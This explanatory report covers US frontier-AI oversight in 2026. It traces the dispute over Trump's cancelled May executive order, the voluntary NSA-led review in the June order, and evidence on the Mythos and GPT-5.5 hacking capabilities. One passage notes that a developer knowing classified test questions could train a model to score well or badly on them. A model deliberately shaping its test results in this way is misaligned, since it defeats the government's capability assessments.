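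| *Silicon override*, Washington Post | Sacks, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and other industry leaders | Sacks before the decision; Musk and Zuckerberg "later on Thursday afternoon" | Three people, but only one for the timing |
| Axios | Mainly Trump's own dislike of regulation; Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg also spoke to him | Wednesday night to Thursday morning | "Sources familiar", but only one for Trump's dislike |
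| Semafor | Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks, through sympathetic White House officials | That week | People familiar with the matter |
| Mint, from the Wall Street Journal | Sacks | A last-minute call | People familiar with the matter, on what Wiles told others |

All five accounts include Sacks, which makes his intervention the best-supported part of the story, but the accounts may share sources. Many of the people likely to talk about that morning had worked on the order and had just seen its signing called off. They would rather blame an outsider's phone call than admit that the president had never liked their draft. Sacks did not respond to Politico's request for comment.

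A single official told Politico that Sacks called Trump "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it". Other reporting supports the claim that the cancellation surprised officials, but not that the call was secret. *Silicon override* says many administration officials had not expected the cancellation, and the Journal reported in September that Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were caught off guard and unhappy. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026), in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*, reported that Bessent had privately expressed alarm at the slow pace even before this latest delay.

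The Journal's evidence about the call is secondhand. Its sources said Wiles had told others that Sacks persuaded Trump. As chief of staff, she was well placed to find out what happened, but if the call surprised her, she presumably learned about it afterward.

Accounts also differ on whether Sacks changed his mind. Officials told Politico they had believed he was generally happy with the order, and one later said he "just thought better of it", according to The Daily Beast. A source told Axios that Sacks "hated it". The Post reported that he could live with the order but wanted a shorter window. That could fit both accounts, since he may have accepted the plan reluctantly and needed little persuading to oppose it.

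#### Musk and Zuckerberg

The roles of the other two men are disputed. Musk called the Post's report false and wrote on X that "the President only spoke to me after declining to sign", according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. He added that he still didn't know what was in the order. Meta also said that Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only after the decision not to sign.

The Post's chronology partly supports them. *Silicon override* opens by crediting calls from industry leaders, including Musk and Zuckerberg, with helping to persuade Trump not to sign. But the only source who gave a sequence placed both men's calls later on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had decided to postpone. According to that source, Trump then told his staff that the order could not move forward. If so, Musk and Zuckerberg did not cause the postponement, but they may have helped turn a short delay into a rejection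 of the draft.

Axios reported that both men had spoken to Trump by Thursday morning, which would contradict the denials. It did not attribute that timing to a source, and neither company had responded to Axios by publication. Because each side issued a specific denial and the two press accounts disagree about the hour, the safest conclusion is that Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump around that time, but nobody has shown that they did so before the signing was called off.

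Musk said he did not know what was in the order, although the White House had briefed representatives of his company, xAI, that week. They may not have passed the details on to him. xAI had also agreed to government testing on May 5, so it was already doing voluntarily much of what the order would have encouraged.

Only Semafor reported that the industry's allies included officials at the National Economic Council and staff in Vice President JD Vance's office. Kahn mentions reports of attempts to get Vance's staff to raise concerns with Trump. Those reports fit Semafor's account but may come from the same people. If Semafor was right, some of Hassett's officials were helping to stop an order that he had compared to drug approval two weeks earlier.

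#### Empty chairs, or Trump himself

Four people gave Politico a less political reason for the delay, saying it was partly because so many chief executives could not come at short notice. Some of Nextgov's sources and two of NBC's also mentioned the absences. Trump likes to sign orders with famous executives around him, so the absences could well have mattered. They would explain picking another day, but not why he criticized the text in front of reporters or why officials then had to renegotiate it.

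One Axios source said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted", using a dismissive name for people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) later put it more mildly, saying that the cancellation followed Sacks's involvement but that Trump was "also not keen" on the order.

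Later events suggest that his opposition was negotiable. Wiles took charge of a group of officials, including Bessent and Cairncross, who were trying to revive the order, while Sacks opposed them, according to *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*, a Wired article. Executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that it could not put off an order forever, because their models were getting more powerful. Officials worked through the weekend before a meeting on Monday, June 1, which Sacks joined remotely. That night Trump approved a 30-day window because he felt enough of the industry supported it, according to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*.

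Trump could have abandoned the order on May 21, when he had already said publicly that it was off, but he approved a shorter version eleven days later. This suggests that he did not simply oppose regulation. Most likely, he had no strong attachment to the draft, Sacks's call gave him a reason to stop it, and he wanted to know that the industry supported the order before he signed anything. The extent of Sacks's power is less clear, because he delayed and shortened the review but did not prevent it.

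### Would voluntary review have become licensing?

Sacks and other technology leaders warned that voluntary vetting would amount to licensing, and that could have come true without any change in the law. If a company skipped the review and criminals then used its model to attack a hospital, its executives would have to explain to Congress, and perhaps to a jury, why they had turned down a free government test. Customers such as banks might also refuse to buy an unreviewed model, and after a few years no sensible company would release one.

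A senior White House official defending the order inadvertently made the same point. "It wasn't mandatory, but we did get an agreement from all of them" to abide by it, the official told Politico, according to The Daily Beast. The companies had good reasons to agree, and OpenAI and Anthropic both favored the plan, but the companies had also seen the Pentagon blacklist Anthropic that spring.

Sacks had further objections, and the officials who drafted the order had answers to them. *Silicon override* sets out both sides:

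- Sacks said that companies might have to hold back small updates to their models. The officials replied that minor updates would not be delayed, and that 90 days was only the upper limit.
- He said that reviews would slow American companies and help China win the AI race. Some officials argued that, without reviews, China could use the new models to attack the United States.
- He said that a future administration could abuse the system. The officials replied that a future administration would not be bound by the order anyway.

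The last reply is weak because Sacks worried that a later president would inherit a working system of tests, thresholds and contacts, and would only have to make it compulsory. A president free to ignore Trump's order would also be free to delete its promise that review is voluntary. However, a president who wanted compulsory rules could write them without an existing system, as Biden did in 2023, so canceling the order would have given limited protection.

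Law professors Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein gave the fullest public reply to the licensing objection. They pointed out that the drafters had foreseen it in Section 3(c) of the May draft, which stated that nothing in the section authorized "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the order was about as modest as a serious response to the risk could be, and noted that it mostly extended the testing CAISI was already doing.

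Section 3(c) addressed the legal objection, because an official who tried to forbid a release could not have cited that section as authority. The practical objection remained, since customers, juries or nervous executives could still have treated a voluntary test as compulsory, regardless of the order's wording. The provision also covered only what "this section" authorized, so officials kept any power they had under other laws, such as the export controls that Lutnick used on Anthropic in June.

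Frazier and Rozenshtein conceded that a voluntary program can become a template for a mandatory one, and that a developer who takes part releases its model later than one who doesn't. They also thought officials could play favorites when helping to choose the "trusted partners" who would see a model early, especially if the test for which models qualified was secret. And they doubted that CAISI had enough staff for the reviews. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, had pointed out that companies released six models during one recent three-month period. If each had spent 90 days in review, CAISI could have been reviewing about six at once.

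They still preferred the order, because canceling it would not keep the government away from new models. Officials would continue to get access privately, on terms that changed from case to case, an arrangement that Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, had called "opaque and essentially lawless". Then, after a serious AI-enabled attack, a White House under great pressure would improvise something much harsher. Frazier was not neutral, since he and Ball had earlier proposed in Lawfare a similar trial period for new models.

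By May there was evidence for the first half of this argument. Kahn cited press reports that the White House had stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, on national security grounds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, yet the government had not examined OpenAI's plans to widen access in the same way. Kahn called this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for one model. The process had developed without an order, and a published rule covering both companies would have made treating them differently harder to defend.

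The second half is a prediction and is harder to assess. A disaster might produce harsh rules whether or not a voluntary program existed. The program might make those rules easier to impose, as Sacks argued. But it would also leave the government with people who knew how to test a model, and they might be able to say which rules would be useless.

Frazier and Rozenshtein went too far on May 26 when they took the cancellation as a sign that opponents objected to the government having any settled role. A week later Trump signed the June order, which gave the government such a role. Sacks praised that order and answered fears of an "FDA for AI" by pointing out that it expressly forbade new licensing, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). The May draft had also ruled out licensing, but Sacks had meanwhile got the review window cut from 90 days to 30. This suggests that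 the length of the review bothered him at least as much as the risk of it becoming compulsory.

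## What the June 2026 order says, compared with the May draft and Biden's order

The executive order Trump signed on June 2, 2026 fills three pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, compared with 36 for Biden's 2023 order. In the text the White House published, Trump instructed only federal officials, not AI companies.

Trump opened the order by attacking burdensome regulation, then conceded that advanced AI raises "new national security considerations" that agencies have to handle together. The remaining sections are nearly all about hacking, so the concession describes them better than the opening line does. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by two researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, instead takes the opening line as setting the tone of the whole order.

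### Cyber defense and the clearinghouse

Section 2 consists mostly of deadlines. Trump gave the Pentagon and the committee that sets security policy for military and classified networks 30 days to make cyber defense a priority, but he didn't specify any steps they had to take.

The order gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian federal networks, more concrete tasks. CISA had to issue directives that civilian agencies must obey, expand programs that use AI for defense, and help rural hospitals, community banks, local utilities and others get security tools. Those tools could include covered frontier models, whose cyber capabilities pass the government's classified threshold. The government could therefore help a rural hospital get the same model it had wanted to examine early out of concern about those capabilities.

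The order provided no new money. The budget office had to look for existing grants that could support AI tools for finding software flaws, and the personnel office had 60 days to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists. In Section 4, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing hacking and fraud laws.

The most unusual part of Section 2 would have the Treasury Department set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. If two AI companies and a bank scanned the same widely used program and found the same flaw, they could use the clearinghouse to avoid repeating each other's work, confirm that the flaw was real, agree on how urgent it was and get the repair to everyone who used the program. Companies could choose whether to take part.

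Treasury is an odd choice for this work. CSIS noted that the departments with most of the government's cyber expertise had only consulting roles. It attributed the choice to concern about banks and to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's own efforts that spring. In his part of the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Ferren suggested that Treasury may be one of the few places with any capacity left after large cuts to the federal cybersecurity workforce. He also doubted that the clearinghouse's task would be easy, because finding a flaw is often simpler than getting a school district or a water plant to install the fix.

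Biden took some similar steps in his 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register). He ordered the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security to run pilot projects using AI to help find and fix flaws in government software, and told the Treasury to publish a report on how banks should manage cyber risks from AI. Unlike Trump, he wanted agencies to work toward making AI security guidelines compulsory for the owners of critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

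### One model's path through Section 3

In Section 3, Trump gave Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic spying and code-breaking agency, 60 days to design a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models.

A hypothetical company has a new model that turns out to be very good at breaking into computers. It plans to give the model to a few banks and security firms on September 1 and to the public on October 1.

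The company would begin by asking the government whether its model was a covered frontier model, and could ask while the model was still in development. The company would have to start the process itself, because Trump assigned no official to look for models that developers hadn't reported. He also set no firm deadline for the government's answer. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute complained about this in a post reproduced in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

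The next step is a classified benchmark, a set of tests of the model's hacking ability. Officials might run the tests themselves or let the company do it. The White House fact sheet published with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes a process "against which industry may assess their models".

The director of the NSA sets the threshold for "covered" status after consulting other officials. The order is less clear about who decides whether a particular model has reached it. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) assumed that the NSA director would make that decision too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) assumed the same, but objected that nobody outside the agencies would be able to catch their mistakes.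 It proposed that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors.

The company might never learn exactly where the threshold is, since officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". Dean Ball, the former White House AI adviser, said that most staff at AI companies have no security clearance, so researchers might not know whether the model they were training was covered. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) added that officials could widen or narrow the review without telling the public.

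A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, which is a good reason to keep them secret. There seems to be much less reason to keep the threshold and the results secret. Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's, suggested that the NSA build a private test and let anyone submit a model to it.

Even an honestly obtained score could be misleading. Nguyen warned that a model can look unremarkable when tested alone and become a potent hacking tool once someone connects it to other software. If the government tried to catch such models by setting the threshold too low, it would overwhelm the few people able to do the reviews.

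Suppose the NSA director decides that the model is covered. That label alone doesn't require the company to do anything, but the company can now give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to "other trusted partners". In this example, the government's access could start on August 2 at the earliest. The government would have to protect the company's trade secrets and guard against leaks by its own staff.

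The 30 days end when the banks and security firms get the model, which may be well before the public does. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* raised the possibility that the company would have to keep the model from outside testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, until the 30 days end.

Trump did not specify what officials should do during the 30 days. Ball asked what the intelligence agencies could do in that time to make a model safer. Ferren thought the purpose was to let defenders use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything like it. That is a sensible aim, but a month is a short time to repair software that thousands of organizations use.

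The June order also does not settle what happens if the tests go badly. Mitchell (2026) reported on May 20, in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, that the draft would put off that question. Under the June order, officials could warn the company or ask it to wait, but Section 3 gives them no power to make it wait.

The company and the government would have to choose the trusted partners together by September 1. Mondaq noted that the order contains no criteria for choosing them, and Chilson found no firm deadline for the government's advice. Being left off the list could hurt a security firm whose competitors were on it. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use such powers against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government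 access to frontier models*. The White House said in its fact sheet that it was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", which is hard to reconcile with helping to choose the partners.

On October 1 the company releases the model to the public, without needing anyone's approval. The whole process could take much longer than a month, because the 30-day limit applies only to the government's early access. Before that, the company might have spent weeks waiting for an answer to its first question and weeks more agreeing on partners.

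### If the developer declines

The order itself sets no penalty for a company that declines review, and the company could release its model the same day. Jones Walker, a law firm, wrote that the scheme resembles oversight but lacks "the ability to say no".

Refusing to take part might still be unwise. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* cites the lawyer Jessica Tillipman, who said a company would need to participate to do business with the federal government. Ferren expected the leading companies to join, if only to prevent tougher rules.

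Section 5 also preserves all the powers agencies have under other laws. Officials used such powers on Anthropic before the voluntary process was in place, and pressed OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to PYMNTS. Under the same section, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If officials kept our imaginary company waiting 60 days instead of 30, it could not sue them for breaking the order.

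### What changed after May 21

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the full May draft, which can be compared directly with the June order. The openings differ only in a few words about which agencies are covered. Officials made only small edits to the cyber defense section, such as changing "Federal agencies" to "agencies". The June order keeps the clearinghouse, the classified benchmark, the NSA director's role and the instructions to prosecutors, and the ban on reading the section as authority for licensing is word for word the same.

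Both substantive changes are in Section 3. The government's early access fell from up to 90 days to up to 30. The June order also has agencies consult the Commerce Secretary "through" the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whereas the May draft had them consult the director. This gave Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a formal but only consultative role in designing the process, which Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security still lead.

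*White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, was therefore accurate in calling the order's text "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) used the same phrase.

Yet CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* called the June order "significantly pared-back", citing the shorter window, the disclaimer of licensing, the companies' influence over which models would count, and the protections for their secrets. All of these except the shorter window were already in the May draft, which Trump declined to sign.

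CyberScoop may have been comparing the order with earlier versions, or with what people had said about them. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that an early draft would have made the review mandatory. If such a draft existed, officials dropped that requirement quickly. By May 8 they were preparing an order without mandatory approval, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026). David Sacks later claimed credit for the language against licensing. If he was right, he had won his most important concession in writing before he called Trump to object.

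Sacks called the cut from 90 days to 30 "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, which is otherwise critical of Sacks, agreed that 90 days was too long because it exceeded a product cycle.

Jones Walker drew the harsher conclusion that the administration must have seen the review window mainly as a burden on competitiveness. The firm argued that cutting the window by two-thirds would have been a serious loss if it had been important for safety. The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because in a voluntary scheme a 30-day review that companies accept is worth more than a 90-day review that they refuse. Someone who cared only about safety might therefore have made the same cut.

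Ball, who opposed the order, thought the concession was "very small" compared with what he had expected from Trump's complaints. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who now works at BGR, wrote that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over the delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". Cooksey is right on the text alone, but Sacks did get a shorter window than the 90 days he had objected to when he spoke to Trump.

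### The order beside Biden's

The table compares Section 3 with the reporting duty in Biden's order. Its entry on publication also covers the detailed framework, which officials finished in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026).

| | Biden order, 2023 | June order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | The president's general authority; Section 3 cites no statute |
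| Duty or choice | Developers had to report | Developers choose whether to take part |
| Trigger | Computing power used in training, initially 10^26 operations (less for biological models) | A classified threshold of cyber capability |
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; models that evade human control | Cyberattacks |
| Who tests | The developer, which reports its results | The government, possibly with the developer |
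| What is published | The threshold; company reports could stay private | Neither the threshold nor, as of September, the framework |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

Under Biden's rule, a company knew before training a model whether it would have to report, because it could count the operations it planned to use. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, because a model trained with less of it may be better at hacking than one trained with more. Trump's officials chose to measure the capability they were worried about, which made it harder to predict when the rule would apply. Ball suspected a less flattering reason for the secrecy, that officials would fail to agree on anything better than 10^26 operations.

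### Did the order reverse the earlier policy?

Observers reached opposite conclusions about the order partly because they compared it with different proposals. CSIS compared it with the licensing that economic adviser Kevin Hassett had floated in May, and concluded that opponents of regulation "still rule the roost". Cooksey compared it with the May draft, found the two practically the same, and so considered the signing a defeat for Sacks.

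Lawyers tended to stress how much the order changed. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) called it the administration's "most significant step toward federal oversight" of AI. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) wrongly called it the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had already examined unreleased models under Trump. CSIS pointed out that most major developers already had testing agreements with CAISI, so for them the order mostly meant dealing with more agencies.

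#### "An idea his own officials once mocked"

In early May, before any text was public, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* accused Trump of reviving a Biden-era idea that his own officials had mocked. Platformer disclosed that its writer's fiancé works at Anthropic. Goldman wrote in Fortune that the administration was considering "broadly similar policies" to Biden's, but with a narrower focus on national security.

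They were right about the mockery, since Sacks had spoken of a "doomer industrial complex". They were also right about the broad idea that the government should learn what a powerful model can do before the public gets it. The reporting duty in Biden's order served that purpose, and according to Fortune (2025), it was the only major part of the order that still had a function when Trump revoked the order.

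But the table shows that Trump did not bring that duty back. His own Commerce Department had continued government testing before release under agreements dating from 2024, so the order did not revive that either. It gave the testing presidential backing and involved the intelligence agencies.

Trump also went further than Biden's order in one way, because officials with access to a model can look for things that the company didn't look for and so couldn't include in its report.

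Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called the order "a rehash" of Biden's order and of bills in Congress, according to CyberScoop, but he was pleased that the NSA would run the classified tests.

#### "Only worse"

Techdirt published Mike Masnick's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026) on May 5, the day after the first reports. Masnick contrasted a light, voluntary program under Biden with a plan to let intelligence agencies approve or reject new models.

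Masnick's comparison is inaccurate about both presidents' policies. He had in mind the voluntary testing agreements of 2024 and left out the reports that Biden's order made mandatory. The order Trump eventually signed in June doesn't give anyone the power to reject a model, and it requires less of companies than Biden's did.

Masnick's other objection was more accurate. He expected the review to move from NIST, a standards agency that many engineers trust, to the NSA. The June order puts the NSA director in charge of the threshold and makes NIST one of several bodies consulted. Hammond, who was glad that the order existed, also wanted a civilian agency at the center. He feared that foreign customers would trust American models less if a spy agency had handled them first. The NSA probably knows more about hacking than any other part of the government, which is a reason to ask it for tests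 and advice but a weaker reason to let it set a secret threshold. The new plan is therefore less open than Biden's.

#### Only "a meaningful step-change"

Sacks, who had advised the administration against regulation, defended the order as voluntary. He wrote that in discussions he had joined, officials agreed it would apply only to models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos. An update like the one from Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would not count.

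A scheme like that would fit the earlier policy fairly well. The July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended that the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks, and left release decisions to developers. The June order is voluntary and deals only with cyber risks, as Sacks claimed. It departs from the plan by giving the NSA the role the plan had offered to CAISI, and by giving officials a say in who gets early access to a model.

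Nothing in the text supports Sacks's account of the "step-change." The NSA director has to set a threshold for how capable a model is, not for how much it has improved. If the threshold is roughly the level of Mythos, the first model to reach it would be a large jump, but every later model at least as capable would also be covered, including minor updates. Within a year or two that could be most new frontier models. To get the result Sacks described, officials would have to keep raising the threshold or exempt small updates in the detailed framework. They may have done so, but they have not made the threshold or the framework public.

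## The explanation from Mythos and the fear of cyberattacks

Most journalists who tried to explain the change attributed it to Mythos, a commercial model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that could find and exploit software flaws on a large scale. In their account, the news frightened security officials and the Treasury, who then wanted the government to see such models before the public did. Axios described Mythos as the first model "to trigger panic". Tech Brew's *The AI laissez-faire era may be over* also cited OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and said the two models had "likely forced" the White House's turn. Tina Nguyen of The Verge, quoted in The Week's *AI*, listed Mythos first among three causes, followed by new foreign rules and the departure of David Sacks.

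This explanation holds only if Mythos was as capable as Anthropic claimed, or officials at least had good reason to think so. Officials also had to know about it, be alarmed by it, and write a policy that reflected their alarm.

### What the models could do

Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7. A technical post published the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model in the evening for a working attack and had one by morning.

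The researchers tested how often a model could turn now-repaired flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos, it produced 181 working attacks.

Mythos gained this ability through general improvements in programming and reasoning, without Anthropic training it specifically for the purpose. Other companies could therefore expect to reach the same ability just by improving their own models.

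Outsiders could check little of this at the time, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and publishing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead posted cryptographic fingerprints of some of its findings so that readers could later confirm it had not changed them. The claim of "thousands" was partly an extrapolation. Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

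Britain's AI Security Institute published the main independent test of Mythos in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. Mythos was the first model to capture the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

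The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. This finding is narrower than many headlines suggested, but plenty of hospitals and local utilities have weakly defended networks.

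Anthropic had estimated that competitors would need six to eighteen months to release something similar, but it took about three weeks. At the end of April, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.5 had finished the same 32-step attack in two of ten attempts and had beaten Mythos on a range of shorter exercises, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives later figures of three successes in ten attempts for GPT-5.5 and six in ten for a newer version of Mythos. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models precisely, but both were clearly ahead of all earlier models.

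The newer version of Mythos also finished the institute's second simulated network, which no model had managed before, in three of ten attempts.

### Was the danger exaggerated?

Some critics thought Anthropic had frightened people over very little. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Newport pointed out that AI models had been finding software flaws for years. Mythos scored 83.1% on one well-known security benchmark and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, a difference Newport called "solid incremental progress."

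Others suspected a commercial motive. *Against Credulous AI Hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the possibility that Anthropic was advertising a model that wasn't ready for release, shortly before selling shares to the public. A draft Anthropic announcement that leaked in March lends this some support. It described the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release, so the company had a business reason as well as a safety reason to hold it back.

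The suspicion that Anthropic had invented or greatly exaggerated Mythos's abilities did not last long. The British institute tested the model, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) judged in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that the results supported Anthropic's claims. Then GPT-5.5 did nearly as well, and OpenAI, as Anthropic's competitor, had nothing to gain from making Anthropic's warnings look accurate.

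Newport's argument is better, and GPT-5.5 partly supports it. If a competitor could catch up in three weeks, Mythos was probably the first of several models to reach about the same level rather than an outlier. The institute had already estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Both new models beat that trend, though it was already steep.

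The jump looks incremental when measured by the average number of steps completed, which rose from 16 of 32 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos. It looks larger when measured by finished attacks, because Opus never finished one and Mythos sometimes did, and an attacker gains much more from the last step than from the sixteenth. Similarly, the increase in benchmark score from 66.6% to 83.1% can look modest, but it means failing about half as often. Newport's point that models had long been able to find flaws doesn't apply to the Firefox result, which measured how well they could exploit them.

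Even an exaggerated danger can explain the White House's behavior if officials believed it was real. By early May, they had an independent test and a second model to consider, as well as a press release. The Washington Examiner's May 29 opinion piece *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026) attacked the administration for abandoning its light-touch policy so quickly. It treated the reaction as a mistake, but did not dispute that officials were reacting to AI's progress.

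### How officials found out

The public learned of Mythos by accident. On March 26, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search them. In one of them, a draft announcement of Mythos, Anthropic called the model "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and predicted a wave of models that would exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond.

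A source told Reuters that Anthropic had briefed senior officials on the model before releasing it, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). The briefing meant that officials did not have to rely on the leak.

About a week before the launch, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned technology executives on a call about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (Varghese, 2026), citing a CNBC report, lists the heads of Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security companies as participants. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* describes an April call with a slightly different guest list, including Elon Musk, and attributes it to a White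 House briefing on Mythos that had worried Vance. The two reports may describe the same call or separate ones. Vance had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris, but he now told the industry, "We all need to work together on this."

### The warnings to banks

On April 7, the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury and told them to prepare for Mythos and similar models. They summoned the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, and JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend. Most of them were already in Washington for other meetings, so they were easier to gather at short notice than some later accounts imply by using the word "emergency".

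Powell's presence is useful evidence because Trump did not control his opinion of Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) cites people familiar with the meeting who said his participation signaled a worry about the whole financial system, separate from the administration's quarrel with the company.

*Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reported that Bessent took a more active part in AI policy after financial institutions themselves warned that advanced models could endanger critical infrastructure. They were particularly worried about the Federal Reserve systems that banks use to send each other money. If attackers stopped those systems, even a bank with perfect security couldn't send payments through them.

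Bankers had worried about hacking long before Mythos. Dimon called it "our biggest risk" and said it had been for years, according to Fortune (2026). When an interviewer asked Dimon and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the panic over Mythos was justified, neither gave a plain yes or no. Mythos seems to have made this fear urgent and spread it to a cabinet secretary who could act on it.

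Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed on Fox News on April 10 that the bank meeting had taken place and spoke of "a sense of urgency". He also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own decision, but Hassett described the release as dependent on the government. He did so three days after the launch and nearly four weeks before the press reported any plan for pre-release review.

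### The April 17 meeting with Anthropic

On April 17, Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Amodei. The meeting was significant because the government was fighting his company in court at the time.

Anthropic had held a Pentagon contract since 2024. According to ASIS International's *Legal Report*, the company would renew it in 2025 only if nobody used its technology for fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted the software for "all lawful uses", and weeks of negotiation failed.

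On February 27, 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from any commercial activity with the company, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). Anthropic was the first American company labeled a supply chain risk. The government had previously reserved the label for firms from adversary countries, such as Huawei, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic as supply-chain risk*.

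On March 26, the day the Mythos leak became public, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, calling it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Good Morning America's *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation for Anthropic* (2026). In the week of the Mythos launch, an appeals court declined for the time being to pause the designation. As late as September, a Pentagon official said it still stood, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

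Seven weeks after the president told the whole government to stop working with Anthropic, two of his most senior officials met with its chief executive. The meeting had a political downside, and officials had little reason to accept it unless they thought the model was important.

Officials also had reasons besides fear to want the meeting. The Treasury and other agencies hoped to use Mythos to find holes in their own systems. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the administration was seeking wider access to the model, though within two weeks it was also urging Anthropic not to give the model to more companies. One official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic. A Trump adviser gave another reason for the meeting, saying that everyone was complaining about the quarrel and somebody had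 to sort out what was true.

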